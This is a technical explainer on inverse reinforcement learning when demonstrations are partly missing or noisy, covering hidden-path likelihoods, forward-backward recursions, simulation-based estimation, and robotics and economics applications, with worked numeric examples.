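Suppose a camera films a run of the two-state process but fails right after the start and works again only for the last state. The record shows that the agent started in A and ended in B, but both actions and the middle state are missing. Three paths fit this record: the move-first run (A, move, B, stay, B), the stay-first run (A, stay, A, move, B), and a run in which the first move fails and the second succeeds (A, move, A, move, B). The observer can't tell which path the agent took, so the probability of the record is the sum of the probabilities of all three.

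### The logarithm of a sum

For a full record, taking the logarithm separates the decisions from each other and turns the transition probabilities into constants. For the incomplete record, the quantity inside the logarithm is

P(record; θ) = 0.8 · π0(move | A) · π1(stay | B) + 0.8 · π0(stay | A) · π1(move | A) + 0.2 · 0.8 · π0(move | A) · π1(move | A).

The logarithm of a sum does not split into the logarithms of its terms, so the decisions no longer contribute separately. The factor 0.8 appears in all three terms, so it still drops out as a constant. The factor 0.2, for the failed first move, appears in only one term and must stay because it makes that path a less likely explanation of the record. Dropping all the transition probabilities, as one can with a full record, would give 1.21 at θ = 1, which is too large to be a probability.

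A noisy record adds one more factor to each term, the probability of that record given the path. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, work out this case for a robot that learns to sort onions by watching a person. Other workers sometimes block the robot's view of the person, and its camera sometimes mistakes a blemished onion for a good one. In their gradient, the transition probabilities and the camera's error rates both stay in the sum.

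### The gradient as a weighted average

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the gradient of P(record) divided by P(record). The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and for each path ∇P(path) = P(path) · ∇log P(path). Therefore

∇log P(record; θ) = Σpaths [P(path; θ) / P(record; θ)] · ∇log P(path; θ).

The ratio in brackets is the probability of the path given the record. So the gradient is the average of the full-observation gradients of all hidden paths, with each path weighted by this probability. If the record is noisy, the sum runs over all paths, and P(path) becomes the joint probability of path and record. Shah and colleagues derive the formula for a record consisting of a single state. Statisticians call the general result Fisher's identity, and *Efficient preconditioned stochastic gradient descent for estimation in latent variable models* (2023) gives it for any smooth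 enough model with hidden variables.

For the record with only the start and the end, at θ = 1, the numbers are:

| Hidden path | Probability | Weight | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, move, B, stay, B) | 0.417 | 0.638 | 0.539 |
| (A, stay, A, move, B) | 0.158 | 0.242 | −0.425 |
| (A, move, A, move, B) | 0.079 | 0.120 | 0.518 |
| Whole record | 0.654 | 1 | 0.304 |

Filling the gap with the most probable path, as if the observer had seen it, would give a gradient of 0.539 instead of 0.304.

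The weights depend on θ, so each step of the descent must recompute them, and this can change the answer completely. Both of the original demonstrations start in A and end in B. If the observer saw only these endpoints, the two records would be identical and their gradients would sum to 0.607 at θ = 1, compared with 0.114 under full observation. As θ rises, the weight of the stay-first path falls from 0.242 at θ = 1 to 0.007 at θ = 5, so its negative gradient contributes less. The probability of each record keeps rising towards 0.96, so the best-fitting θ is infinite instead of 1.16.

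### More than one valley

Missing data can also make the negative log-likelihood non-convex, even if the dynamics are deterministic and the reward is linear. This follows from Louis's identity, which *Bayesian copula-based modelling for multi-type spatio-temporal epidemic data* (2026) uses alongside Fisher's identity. For a single parameter θ, the curvature of the negative log-likelihood equals the weighted average of the paths' own curvatures minus the variance of their gradients. The variance is zero when the record is complete, because only one path is possible. When data are missing, the gradients can differ so much between paths that their variance exceeds the average curvature, which makes the overall curvature negative.

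Suppose the observer knows that the agent started in A and that its last action was "stay", but nothing else. An agent that likes B would probably have moved there and stayed, while an agent that dislikes B would probably have stayed in A throughout:

| θ | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the last action is "stay" | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

At θ = 0, the average curvature is 0.39 and the variance of the gradients is 0.70, so the negative log-likelihood curves downwards. Gradient descent sends θ to minus infinity if it starts at −1 and to plus infinity if it starts at 1.

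### Counting the paths

Three paths are easy to list, but the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the gap. With 10 states and 4 actions, each unseen time step has up to 40 combinations of state and action, so 20 unseen steps have up to 40²⁰ paths, or about 10³². A computer that evaluated a billion paths per second would need more than three million billion years to compute one gradient. With a full record of the same 20 steps, computing the gradient requires one planning step and 20 look-ups.

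Many of these paths are impossible, since a car can't jump across a city, but usually too many remain to list. Some records have enough structure for a recursion to compute the sum without listing its terms. Otherwise one has to approximate the sum, and a poor approximation can be worse than none. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) took 1,832 taxi routes on a network of 7,288 road links and deleted a stretch from the middle of each. One method filled the gaps by listing only the paths up to a fixed search depth, 5 or 8, and ignored any gap that no such path could bridge. When the probability of deleting a link was high, this method recovered the reward less well than leaving out every gap. Mai and colleagues attribute the failure to the incomplete list of paths. An exact calculation on the same data did better than leaving out every gap, so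 the gaps contained usable information.

### Records that summarize a path

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski address the most general version of the problem. They model the observer's record with a summary function σ, which gives the probability of each possible record for a given path. The function can delete states, blur them, or reduce the path to one number. In their example, Alice walks to work by a route she keeps secret, and the observer knows only how long each walk takes. If the routes pass through different scenery, the observer may be able to infer from the durations which scenery she prefers.

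Demonstrations often leave out some states or actions. Logging a computer user's clicks is much easier than tracking their eyes, and poker players hide their cards. Companies may also release only summaries to protect people's privacy.

The likelihood has the same form as before, with one sum for each record:

L(θ) = Πi Σpaths P(record i | path) · P(path; θ).

When the record contains only the start and end of the two-state process, P(record | path) is 1 for the three compatible paths and 0 for all others. If σ returns the whole path, only one term in each sum is non-zero and the formula becomes the ordinary likelihood. To evaluate the formula exactly, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski require a finite number of states and actions and a maximum path length. Even then, finding all the plausible paths can be difficult.

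### Replacing the sum with simulation

Their Monte Carlo estimate avoids listing every path. For a given θ, it finds the agent's policy, simulates N runs with it, and averages P(record | path) over these runs. More probable paths turn up more often in the simulation, so the average doesn't need to weight them by their probabilities. A simulator that can draw the next state is therefore enough, without a formula for the transition probabilities.

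In the two-state process at θ = 1, about 654 of 1,000 simulated runs would end in B, and the estimate would typically be within 0.015 of the true probability. This works because the record is so coarse that most runs match it. A detailed record is much harder to match by chance. If an agent chooses between two actions at random 20 times, about one simulated run in a million reproduces a given sequence of choices. With 1,000 runs, the estimate would nearly always be zero. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski add 1/N to each estimate to avoid zeros, but then all records that the simulation never reproduces get the same estimate.

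The other method, approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), compares whole datasets. It simulates as many records as the observer has and measures how much they differ from the real ones, using a discrepancy that the analyst chooses. The likelihood of θ is then approximately the probability that the discrepancy is at most a tolerance ε. This would be exact if ε were 0 and the discrepancy were zero only for identical datasets, but almost no simulation would match the real data exactly.

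For example, suppose seven of ten runs from A ended in B. The probability of exactly seven is 0.25 at θ = 1 and 0.07 at θ = 0, a ratio of 3.8. If the analyst accepts simulated datasets with six, seven or eight, the probabilities are 0.67 and 0.24, a ratio of 2.8. The tolerance makes matches more frequent but weakens the evidence for one θ over another. ABC needs only a way to turn a simulated path into a record, not a formula for P(record | path).

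### Why they gave up gradient descent

In the slides for their 2018 conference talk, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski describe traditional inverse reinforcement learning as gradient descent on the likelihood, which is tractable when the observer has every state and action. They use a different method when the observer has only summaries, because each evaluation of the likelihood then takes a lot of computation and the gradient of the estimates is unavailable. The remaining uncertainty about θ is also probably large, so a single best value would not be informative enough.

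They instead use Bayesian optimization, which fits a smooth statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the values of θ tried so far. The model predicts the log-likelihood (or, for ABC, the discrepancy) at every other θ and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The next θ to try is one where the model predicts a good value or is very uncertain. After a fixed number of trials, the fitted surface replaces the likelihood, and sampling from it gives a range of plausible parameters.

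Simulation noise makes slopes hard to estimate from likelihood values alone. In the two-state process, comparing 1,000 simulated runs at θ = 1 with another 1,000 at θ = 1.1 would give a slope of about 0.29 with a typical error of 0.32. With the weighted-gradient formula, we can instead simulate 1,000 runs at θ = 1, keep the 654 or so that end in B, and average their full-observation gradients, which reduces the typical error to 0.016.

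Missing data alone therefore does not rule out gradient descent. But this calculation needs a softly optimal agent and a transition model from which to compute each path's gradient. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski assume a strictly optimal agent, for which the likelihood is flat except where the best action changes, so a gradient would not help even if the computer could sum over every path.

Bayesian optimization works best with few parameters. The researchers' grid-world tests used 200 trials for two reward weights and 600 for three, and each trial required solving the planning problem. Their slides list the number of parameters and the repeated planning as the main obstacles to solving larger problems.

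### Grid worlds with only the start and the path length

In these tests, an agent starts at the edge of a square grid and walks to a goal in the centre. Each cell may have several kinds of terrain, and the unknown parameters are how much the agent dislikes each kind. One move in twenty goes in a random direction. The observer sees only the starting cell and the number of steps, as in the example of Alice's walk.

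To compare running times, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski simulated 200 records on grids of increasing size and timed one evaluation with each method. They left out the terrain because longer detours would have made the exact method infeasible. The exact method's running time still rose steeply with grid size, since the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. The Monte Carlo and ABC methods, with 1,000 simulated runs each, took about the same time and slowed down much less.

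They then compared how well the methods recovered two or three terrain weights on 9 × 9 and 11 × 11 grids. Over 30 runs, the exact method and the two approximations showed no statistically significant difference in the error of the weights or in predicting path lengths on new data. All three did better than random guesses. On larger grids, where the exact method was infeasible, the approximations still recovered the weights reliably.

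These results support the approximations for small problems of this kind, but the test conditions were favourable. For the comparison with the exact method, the authors removed all paths longer than 12 steps, which left 97 percent of the records on the smaller grid and 93 percent on the larger. They also chose well-separated true weights, partly to make them easier to identify. Thirty runs might also be too few to detect a small difference in accuracy.

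### Menu searches from completion times

The other test used data from people searching for an item in a drop-down menu. Eye-tracking is often too inaccurate for small menus, but a computer can easily time each search. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski used a model from cognitive science in which an agent looks at one of eight menu items at a time and loses reward for every millisecond the search takes. Each record contained only the completion time and whether the target was in the menu.

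They estimated how long each look lasts, how long selecting an item takes, and how often the user remembers the whole menu. The first two help determine the time penalty for an action, so they count as reward parameters, while the third belongs to the transition model. That model existed only as a computer program, so they used approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), with a discrepancy based on the averages and spreads of the completion times.

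The best fit had looks of 260 milliseconds, a selection time of 50 milliseconds and a recall probability of 0.80. Its predictions were close for the times but not for the number of eye movements, which the fit had not used:

| Measurement | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time, target absent | 430 ms | 470 ms |
| Time, target present | 980 ms | 970 ms |
| Eye movements, target absent | 1.4 | 1.9 |
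| Eye movements, target present | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The model can therefore get the total time roughly right while being wrong about the hidden path. Longer looks slow the search and better recall speeds it up, so increasing both can leave the completion time unchanged. Completion times alone left considerable uncertainty about the recall probability and the selection time.

The study required five billion simulated searches, because each of its 1,000 trials trained a policy on five million. According to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026), many newer methods train a neural network once on simulated data, and the network can then analyse each new observation with little computation. *CogFormer* (2026) extends this approach to whole families of cognitive models. For inverse reinforcement learning, the training data would still have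 to include policies for many values of θ, so these methods would still require computation for planning.

### When the record says little about θ

A better algorithm cannot recover information that the record lacks. Suppose the observer of the two-state process records only the length of each run. Every run has two decisions, so the record has probability 1 for every θ. The likelihood is easy to compute, but its gradient is always zero, so the observer cannot learn what the agent wants from any number of such records.

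Most records are somewhere in between. Fisher information measures how much we learn about θ from one record on average, and in large samples the variance of the best estimate is 1 divided by the total information. At θ = 1, a fully observed run from A provides 0.353 units. A record of its last state alone provides 0.174, so an observer who sees only last states needs about twice as many runs for the same accuracy. *Noise Benefits in Expectation-Maximization Algorithms* (2014) gives the general rule, the missing information principle, that the information in the observed data equals the information in the complete data minus the missing information.

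How much information is lost depends on what the agent could have done as well as on how much of the record is missing. In the grid-world tests, the same type of record determined the terrain weights accurately in some cases and left a wide range of weights possible in others. In one typical case, it determined the ratio of two weights well but not their overall size.

Shah and colleagues give examples in which a robot sees only the state of a room after a person has acted in it. An unbroken vase near the person's likely route suggests that the person avoided it. The robot can learn little from the final state about whether the person likes walking on carpets, since the room looks the same either way. In another room, a train is running and one battery is gone. Wanting the train to run and wanting to get rid of batteries explain this almost equally well.

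In another example, the vase stands far from any sensible route between the person's known starting point and goal. The robot infers almost no preference about the vase and breaks it on its way somewhere else. A full record of the walk would hardly help, because a person on that route never has to choose between taking a shortcut and keeping the vase intact. When the robot treats every starting point as equally likely, it avoids the vase, because taking the shortest route from some of those points would have broken it.

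A dataset can also look complete but lack something the demonstrator knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who always give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If nobody recorded the blood pressure, standard methods estimate that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. In the soft model with a single decision, the estimated reward of B would exceed that of A by log 3, or about 1.10, for every patient. More records of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

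A sum over hidden paths cannot correct this error unless the analyst knows what is missing and how it behaves. Benac and colleagues therefore look for signs of missing information instead of trying to reconstruct it. They fit one reward to all the recorded data, then find the smallest change to that fixed reward in each run that would make the recorded actions look nearly optimal. Larger changes suggest that more information may be missing. They report that the size of the changes grew in proportion to the missing information and was little affected by gaps in unimportant features. But the method assumes that the doctors are experts, so if some of them chose carelessly, it would attribute their mistakes to missing data.

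## Which incomplete records can still be handled exactly or nearly so?

The number of hidden paths grows exponentially with the length of a gap, but adding up their probabilities need not take exponential time. For example, multiplying out twenty brackets of four terms each gives about a trillion products, but adding up each bracket first gives the same answer with 60 additions and 19 multiplications. The likelihood of an incomplete record often allows this shortcut because the process is Markov. The agent's next state depends only on its current state and action, so the rest of the calculation is the same for all paths that meet in one state and needs to be done only once.

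### States without actions

Suppose the observer sees every state but none of the actions. The agent must have taken some action between each pair of neighbouring states, so the probability of the record is

P(states) = P(s0) · Πt Σa πt(a | st) · T(st+1 | st, a).

Each transition has its own sum with one term per action, so the log-likelihood splits into one part per transition and takes little longer to compute than with a full record.

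In the two-state process, the states usually determine the action, because only "move" leads from A to B and only "stay" keeps the agent in B. But A followed by A could be a "stay" or a failed "move". At θ = 1, this transition has probability 0.286 + 0.714 × 0.2 = 0.429, so "stay" is about twice as likely as a failed "move". Allowing for both actions changes the gradient of the stay-first run from −0.425 to −0.111.

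Without the actions, the calculation is still exact, but the record contains less information about θ. For the two recorded runs together, the best-fitting θ rises from 1.16 to about 3.1, and an infinite θ fits less than 1 percent worse. A high θ makes the opening "stay" very improbable, but when the actions are missing, the remaining record could be the result of bad luck even if θ is high.

Economists face this problem when they see the results of a decision but not the decision. Hu and Xin (2020), in *Identification and estimation of dynamic structural models with unobserved choices*, give conditions under which such data still determine both the choice probabilities and the transition rules. They need extra conditions because they don't assume a known transition model. If the failure rate of "move" were unknown in the two-state process, frequent transitions from A to A could mean either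 that the agent likes A or that moves often fail.

### Noisy and missing steps

Now suppose the observer gets a reading o at each step, such as a blurred image. If the reading depends only on the state and action at that step, with known probabilities O(o | s, a), the forward algorithm for hidden Markov models can add up all the hidden paths. It stores one number per state, αt(s), which is the probability that the agent is in s at time t and that all earlier readings came out as recorded. It starts with the probabilities of the starting states and updates them with

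αt+1(s') = Σs,a αt(s) · O(ot | s, a) · πt(a | s) · T(s' | s, a).

The probability of the record is the sum of the final α values, each weighted by the probability of the last reading. One pass takes about as much computation as a planning step. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 unseen steps, the pass adds up 8,000 terms instead of 10³² paths.

For example, suppose a run of the two-state process starts in A and ends in B, and a camera that is right nine times in ten reports B at the middle step. At θ = 1, the agent is in A at that step with probability 0.429 and in B with probability 0.571. Multiplying these by the camera's chances of reporting B in each state, 0.1 and 0.9, gives 0.043 and 0.514. The agent then moves to the final B with probability 0.552 from A and 0.731 from B, so the record has probability 0.043 × 0.552 + 0.514 × 0.731 = 0.399.

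If a reading is missing for reasons unrelated to the agent, O is 1 for every state and action. But sometimes a missing reading can show where the agent was. If a camera covers B but not A and records nobody at the middle step, the agent must have been in A. The analyst can account for this by setting O to 1 for states out of view and 0 for states in view.

The gradient doesn't require listing paths either. A second pass, backwards from the end, combines with the first to give the probability of each state and action at each step, given the whole record. The weighted average over hidden paths then becomes

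∇log P(record) = Σt Σs,a P(st = s, at = a | record) · ∇log πt(a | s).

For the record that contains only the start in A and the end in B, the four possible decisions contribute as follows at θ = 1:

| Decision | Probability given the record | Gradient if seen | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "move" in A, first | 0.759 | 0.270 | 0.205 |
| "stay" in A, first | 0.241 | −0.673 | −0.163 |
| "stay" in B, second | 0.638 | 0.269 | 0.172 |
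| "move" in A, second | 0.362 | 0.248 | 0.090 |

They add up to 0.304, the same as the average over the three hidden paths. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same two passes when the record contains the states and actions but not which of several learned skills the agent was using at each step.

### Learning from the last state alone

Shah and colleagues derived a version that needs only a forward pass after planning, for a robot that sees a single state at the end of a person's actions. It stores two quantities for each state: p, the probability of being there, and G, the gradient of that probability. Let g(s, a) be the gradient of log π(a | s). Then

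pt+1(s') = Σs,a pt(s) · πt(a | s) · T(s' | s, a),

Gt+1(s') = Σs,a T(s' | s, a) · πt(a | s) · [pt(s) · g(s, a) + Gt(s)].

G starts at zero. Each step adds the effect of the latest decision to the effects carried over from earlier ones, and the gradient of the log-likelihood is G divided by p at the observed state. For a run from A at θ = 1:

| Time | p of A | p of B | G of A | G of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
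| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first decision | 0.429 | 0.571 | −0.154 | 0.154 |
| End | 0.346 | 0.654 | −0.199 | 0.199 |

An observer who finds the agent in B again gets a gradient of 0.199 / 0.654 = 0.304. The two values of G always cancel because the probabilities add up to 1.

Shah and colleagues built an algorithm on these recursions, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, and tested it in 2019 on small grid worlds. In each one, a designer gives the robot a reward that leaves out something the person cares about. The robot infers the person's reward from the state it finds and adds it to the designer's. The table compares this with following the designer's reward alone and with two general penalties, one for changing any feature of the room and one for making states unreachable:

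| Task | Designer's reward alone | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a room without breaking a vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Also avoid a moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Collect apples without being told to | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, as instructed | succeeds | partly | partly | succeeds |
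| Keep it supplied without instructions | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from the person's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The penalty for change did badly with the train because the robot immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. A single state can reveal a task as well as things to avoid. In the apples example, two apples have been added to the basket since the start, which suggests that somebody wanted them there. The failure in the last row is the distant vase case described earlier. The researchers designed these worlds to show particular properties, with known dynamics and hand-written features, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well the method would work in real rooms.

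Knowing the starting state can also lead the algorithm to infer too much from a few paths. In one example, most routes from the known start to the door crossed carpet, so the algorithm inferred that the person slightly liked carpet. When it treated every starting state as equally likely, the inferred preference nearly disappeared.

The result also depends on how long the algorithm assumes the person has been acting. If the assumed time is too short, almost any goal could explain the one or two actions, so the inferred reward stays vague. If it is too long, the algorithm still learns what to avoid, since a vase that stays intact for longer is stronger evidence of care. But it becomes worse at learning tasks, because it infers that someone who collected only two apples in 100 time steps didn't want them much.

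The recursions need a list of all states, which is impossible to make for a simulated robot with continuous joint angles and velocities. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, therefore sample past paths instead of summing over all of them. They train one network to guess the action that led to a given state and another to guess the state before it. Applying both repeatedly, starting from the observed state, gives a possible past. The algorithm then runs the current policy forwards from the beginning of that past, and moves θ towards the features of the backward run and away from those of the forward run. It starts with pasts one step long and lengthens them once the gradient becomes small.

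Their gradient leaves out the correction for luck, on the grounds that it is zero on average. The correction does average to zero over many records, but not for a single one, because paths that end in the observed state have more lucky outcomes than average. For the run from A to B at θ = 1, leaving it out changes the gradient from 0.304 to 0.413. The omission should have had little effect in their tests, where the physics is deterministic.

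Lindner and colleagues report fairly good performance on the original tasks from a small number of observed states. In some cases a single state was enough to reproduce a skill, such as a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg. These simulated states include velocities, so they contain more information than a photograph. The reward had to be linear in features that a network had learned beforehand, because with a fully flexible reward, the best explanation of a single state could be that the agent wants to be in exactly that state.

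### Path lengths and other totals

In Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's grid-world tests, the exact method was slow because it listed paths. The likelihood of a starting cell and a path length needs only a forward pass if the goal is absorbing, meaning that an agent that reaches it stays there. A path has length L exactly when the agent is at the goal at time L but was not there at time L − 1, so

P(length = L) = pL(goal) − pL−1(goal).

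Suppose runs of the two-state process end when the agent reaches B, and the agent chooses its action in A by flipping a fair coin. It then leaves A with probability 0.4 at each step. The probability that it has reached B is 0.4 after one step and 0.64 after two, so a path has length 2 with probability 0.64 − 0.4 = 0.24. On an 11 × 11 grid with four directions and paths of up to 12 steps, the forward pass adds at most about 23,000 terms, while a single starting cell can have up to 17 million routes. If the agent is softly optimal, the recursion for G gives the gradient in the same way.

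Other totals require a counter. To find the probability that a run spends exactly one time step in B, the forward pass stores a separate number for each combination of state and count so far. At θ = 1, a run from A has a count of 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.192, 0.390 and 0.417, respectively. The observer with the least information in the running example knows only that two runs spent an average of 1.5 time steps in B. One run must then have a count of 1 and the other a count of 2, so the likelihood of this average is 2 × 0.390 × 0.417, or about 0.33. One can therefore compute an exact likelihood even from a feature average alone, at least in a small process.

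The exact sum is therefore practical when the states are few enough to list, the transition model is known, and the record depends on the path only through something that a small memory can track step by step, such as a step count. An unordered list of which of 30 shops a person visited does not meet the last condition, because the recursion would have to distinguish more than a billion possible sets of shops for each location.

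The first condition has one important exception. *Does Calibration Pick the Right Model?* (2026), which fits models of income risk, notes that the Kalman filter does the same job for continuous hidden states if the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian. Other continuous models generally have no closed-form recursion, so the paper replaces the continuous state with a finite chain and runs the forward algorithm on that. The linear case is of limited use for inverse reinforcement learning, since an agent that chooses among a few separate actions doesn't produce linear dynamics.

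### Gaps of unknown length

When a taxi loses its GPS signal, the record shows the last road link before the gap and the first one after it, but may not show how many links the driver used in between. A forward pass handles one length at a time, so the analyst has to add up the results for every possible length. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of going from one link to the next under the current policy. The sum over all lengths is then

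I + P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹,

provided that the driver eventually arrives somewhere and stops. Mai and colleagues use this to replace the sum over paths with a system of linear equations. All gaps in trips to the same destination share a single system, so its size doesn't depend on the number of gaps. The gradient takes one more system for each feature.

They describe the solution as the probability of reaching the second link from the first, but the equations give the expected number of visits to it. The two agree only if the driver can't return to a link. Suresh and Doshi criticize the method for requiring a process without cycles, a condition they consider hard to meet in practice. If a driver reaches a link with probability 0.9 and, after each visit, returns to it with probability 0.2, the expected number of visits is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, which can't be a probability. Dividing it by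 1.25, the expected number of visits for a driver who starts on that link, recovers 0.9. This correction works with or without cycles, and both expected numbers of visits come from the same matrix.

Planning also becomes linear here because each turn leads to a known road. With deterministic dynamics and no discounting, taking the exponential of the soft value equation turns it into

exp V(s) = Σa exp r(s) · exp V(s'),

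where s' is the link that a leads to. On the complete taxi data, solving this directly took 1.5 seconds for each evaluation of the likelihood and its gradient, compared with 96 seconds by repeated iteration. The fitted weights were nearly the same. A solution isn't guaranteed, though. If driving in circles has too small a cost, the sum over ever longer routes is infinite.

For the trips with deleted stretches, Mai and colleagues scored the learned rewards by how likely they made the complete trips. When each link had less than a 40 percent chance of removal, accounting for the gaps made no visible difference compared with ignoring them. At 90 percent, the exact method did clearly better than ignoring the gaps, and its results varied less over ten repetitions. The exact method needed hardly any more computation as the gaps grew.

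### Expectation maximization for robots that are out of view

Robotics researchers mostly took a different route. In the application of Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a robot hides near a corridor and tries to learn the route of a patrolling robot, so that it can slip past unseen. It sees the patroller perfectly in part of the corridor and not at all elsewhere. The first methods simply ignored the unseen states. Bogert and colleagues (2016) instead fill them in with expectation maximization, which alternates two steps:

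1. **Expectation.** Use the current θ to compute the average feature counts over all ways of completing the record.
2. **Maximization.** Treat these averages as if someone had observed them, and fit θ by feature matching.

For the record that shows only the start in A and the end in B, θ = 1 gives an expected count of 1.64. The softly optimal policy with that count has θ = 2.83, so one round moves θ from 1 to 2.83. The next expected count is 1.80, above the limit of 1.76 for this process, so θ grows without bound. Gradient ascent on the likelihood also sends θ to infinity, but in many small steps.

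The second step is a convex problem, but the full procedure can end in a local optimum, so Arora and colleagues repeat it from random starting points and keep the solution with the highest entropy. Their online version processes new sightings in batches and keeps only a running average of the earlier feature counts. In simulation it learned about as well as refitting to all the sightings and was much faster, so the intruder ran out of time less often.

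In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, Shahryari and Doshi (2017) let the intruder hear the patroller as well as see it. Sound intensity falls with the square of the distance, so the loudness suggests where the patroller is, and a change in loudness suggests which way it is moving. The exact expectation step lists every trajectory, which is infeasible for all but the smallest problems, so they use Gibbs sampling, which redraws one hidden state or action at a time, given its neighbours. With real robots, the intruder using this method reached its goal unseen in 7 of 10 runs. It succeeded in 4 of 10 when it picked the most likely state and action at each step and treated them as the true record, and in 1 of 10 when it set off at a random time. Ten runs per method are too few to show that Gibbs sampling works better than picking the most likely states and actions.

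The expectation step can be computed without listing or sampling trajectories. Feature counts add up over time, so the step needs only the probability of each state and action at each time, which the forward and backward passes provide. Bogert and Doshi (2021), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, say that they could use these passes, but prefer sampling because a camera can produce hundreds of detections per second, some of them caused by other objects. If the dynamics are deterministic, changing a single state makes the path impossible, so a sampler that redraws one item at a time gets stuck, and they redraw the whole path instead. On a 5 × 5 grid with 40 detections per step, their method did nearly as well as one that used the true trajectories, even with up to 13 distracting objects, provided that it was given a reasonable estimate of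 which object caused each detection.

Suresh and Doshi replace the alternation with gradient ascent on the likelihood combined with a prior on θ, summing over the hidden parts of the record. They call this marginal maximum a posteriori estimation. To shorten the sum, they search for completions of each gap that fit what comes before and after it. In their onion-sorting task, with 144 states and 5 actions, a forward pass would take about 100,000 multiplications per step, so an exact sum was feasible there too.

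They learned from 12 recordings with about four hidden states each and an error rate of roughly 30 percent. The robot then sorted 50 artificial onions with each learned policy:

| Method | Share of binned onions that were blemished | Share of blemished onions that it binned |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal estimation | 92% | 77% |
| Expectation maximization | 62% | 64% |

Marginal estimation was also more than ten times as fast on this task, though slightly slower on a 4 × 4 grid. The two methods also differ in their priors and their models of the demonstrator, so the comparison does not show that summing directly is better than alternating.

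### Things the agent knew and the record lacks

The same recursions apply if the record contains all the physical states and actions but leaves out something else that guided the agent. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026), the missing variable is the agent's current intention. An animal might switch between looking for food and looking for shelter, with a different reward function for each. The paper fits the rewards by expectation maximization, assuming a known transition model. If there are three possible intentions, the forward pass stores only three numbers per step.

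Economists have studied the general case for longer. *Hidden Rust Models* (Connault, 2014) adds a hidden state to Rust's model of choice and shows that the extended model stays tractable if everything is discrete. Connault also proves that if the data determine the parameters at one parameter value, they do so at almost every value, so an analyst needs to check only one. These results are also relevant to softly optimal agents, which follow the same choice model.

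The hidden variable can also be the agent's memory. A courier may get a reward for reaching the office only if it has already collected a parcel, and the record may not show whether it has. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) addresses a harder version, in which the learner must use an optimal policy to infer both the rewards and the small automaton that tracks the task.

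All of these methods need a guess about what kind of thing is missing, but Benac and colleagues use reward changes as a sign of missing information without such a guess. In a navigation test where one hidden fact told the agent to turn left or right, the average change had size 1.2. It was 1.1 when the same fact governed two junctions and 2.7 when each junction had its own hidden fact. In records of treatment for low blood pressure in intensive care, the change had size 5.6 with all recorded variables and 13.7 with only the time. Adding variables that barely predict treatment to the time gave 13.6.

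With all variables included, allowing these changes raised the share of correctly predicted treatments from 63 to 89 percent. Each run has its own parameters, fitted to the same actions they then predict, so some of this improvement would occur even if nothing were missing.

### When the agent cannot see its own state

So far, the agent has always known its own state. If it doesn't, even a perfect record of states and actions can mislead the observer. For example, a maintenance manager can't see the wear inside an engine and has to decide from indirect signs. Such an agent plans with a belief, a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every action and signal.

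Suppose the agent in the two-state process can't tell whether its first "move" succeeded, and afterwards assigns probability 0.8 to being in B. At θ = 1, "stay" is worth 1.6 and "move" is worth 0.96, so the agent stays with probability 0.65 whether it is in A or B. An observer who sees the true states and assumes the agent sees them too would infer θ = 0.64 from the choices in B. The same observer would infer θ = −0.8 from the choices in A, after a failed move, and conclude that the agent dislikes B.

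If the observer also has the agent's signals, Bayes' rule gives the agent's belief at every step, and the likelihood again splits into one factor per decision. Planning is then the hard part, because the soft value must be known for beliefs instead of for a short list of states. With two actions and two possible signals, each belief can lead to four others, so there can be about a million different beliefs after ten steps. Choi and Kim extended inverse reinforcement learning to agents that act on beliefs in 2011.

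If the signals are missing as well, the observer must also sum over the beliefs the agent might have held. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a filter that does this for an observer who knows the true states and infers an adversary's beliefs from its actions. The filter is an exact recursion, like the forward algorithm, but the number of beliefs it must track grows exponentially with time.
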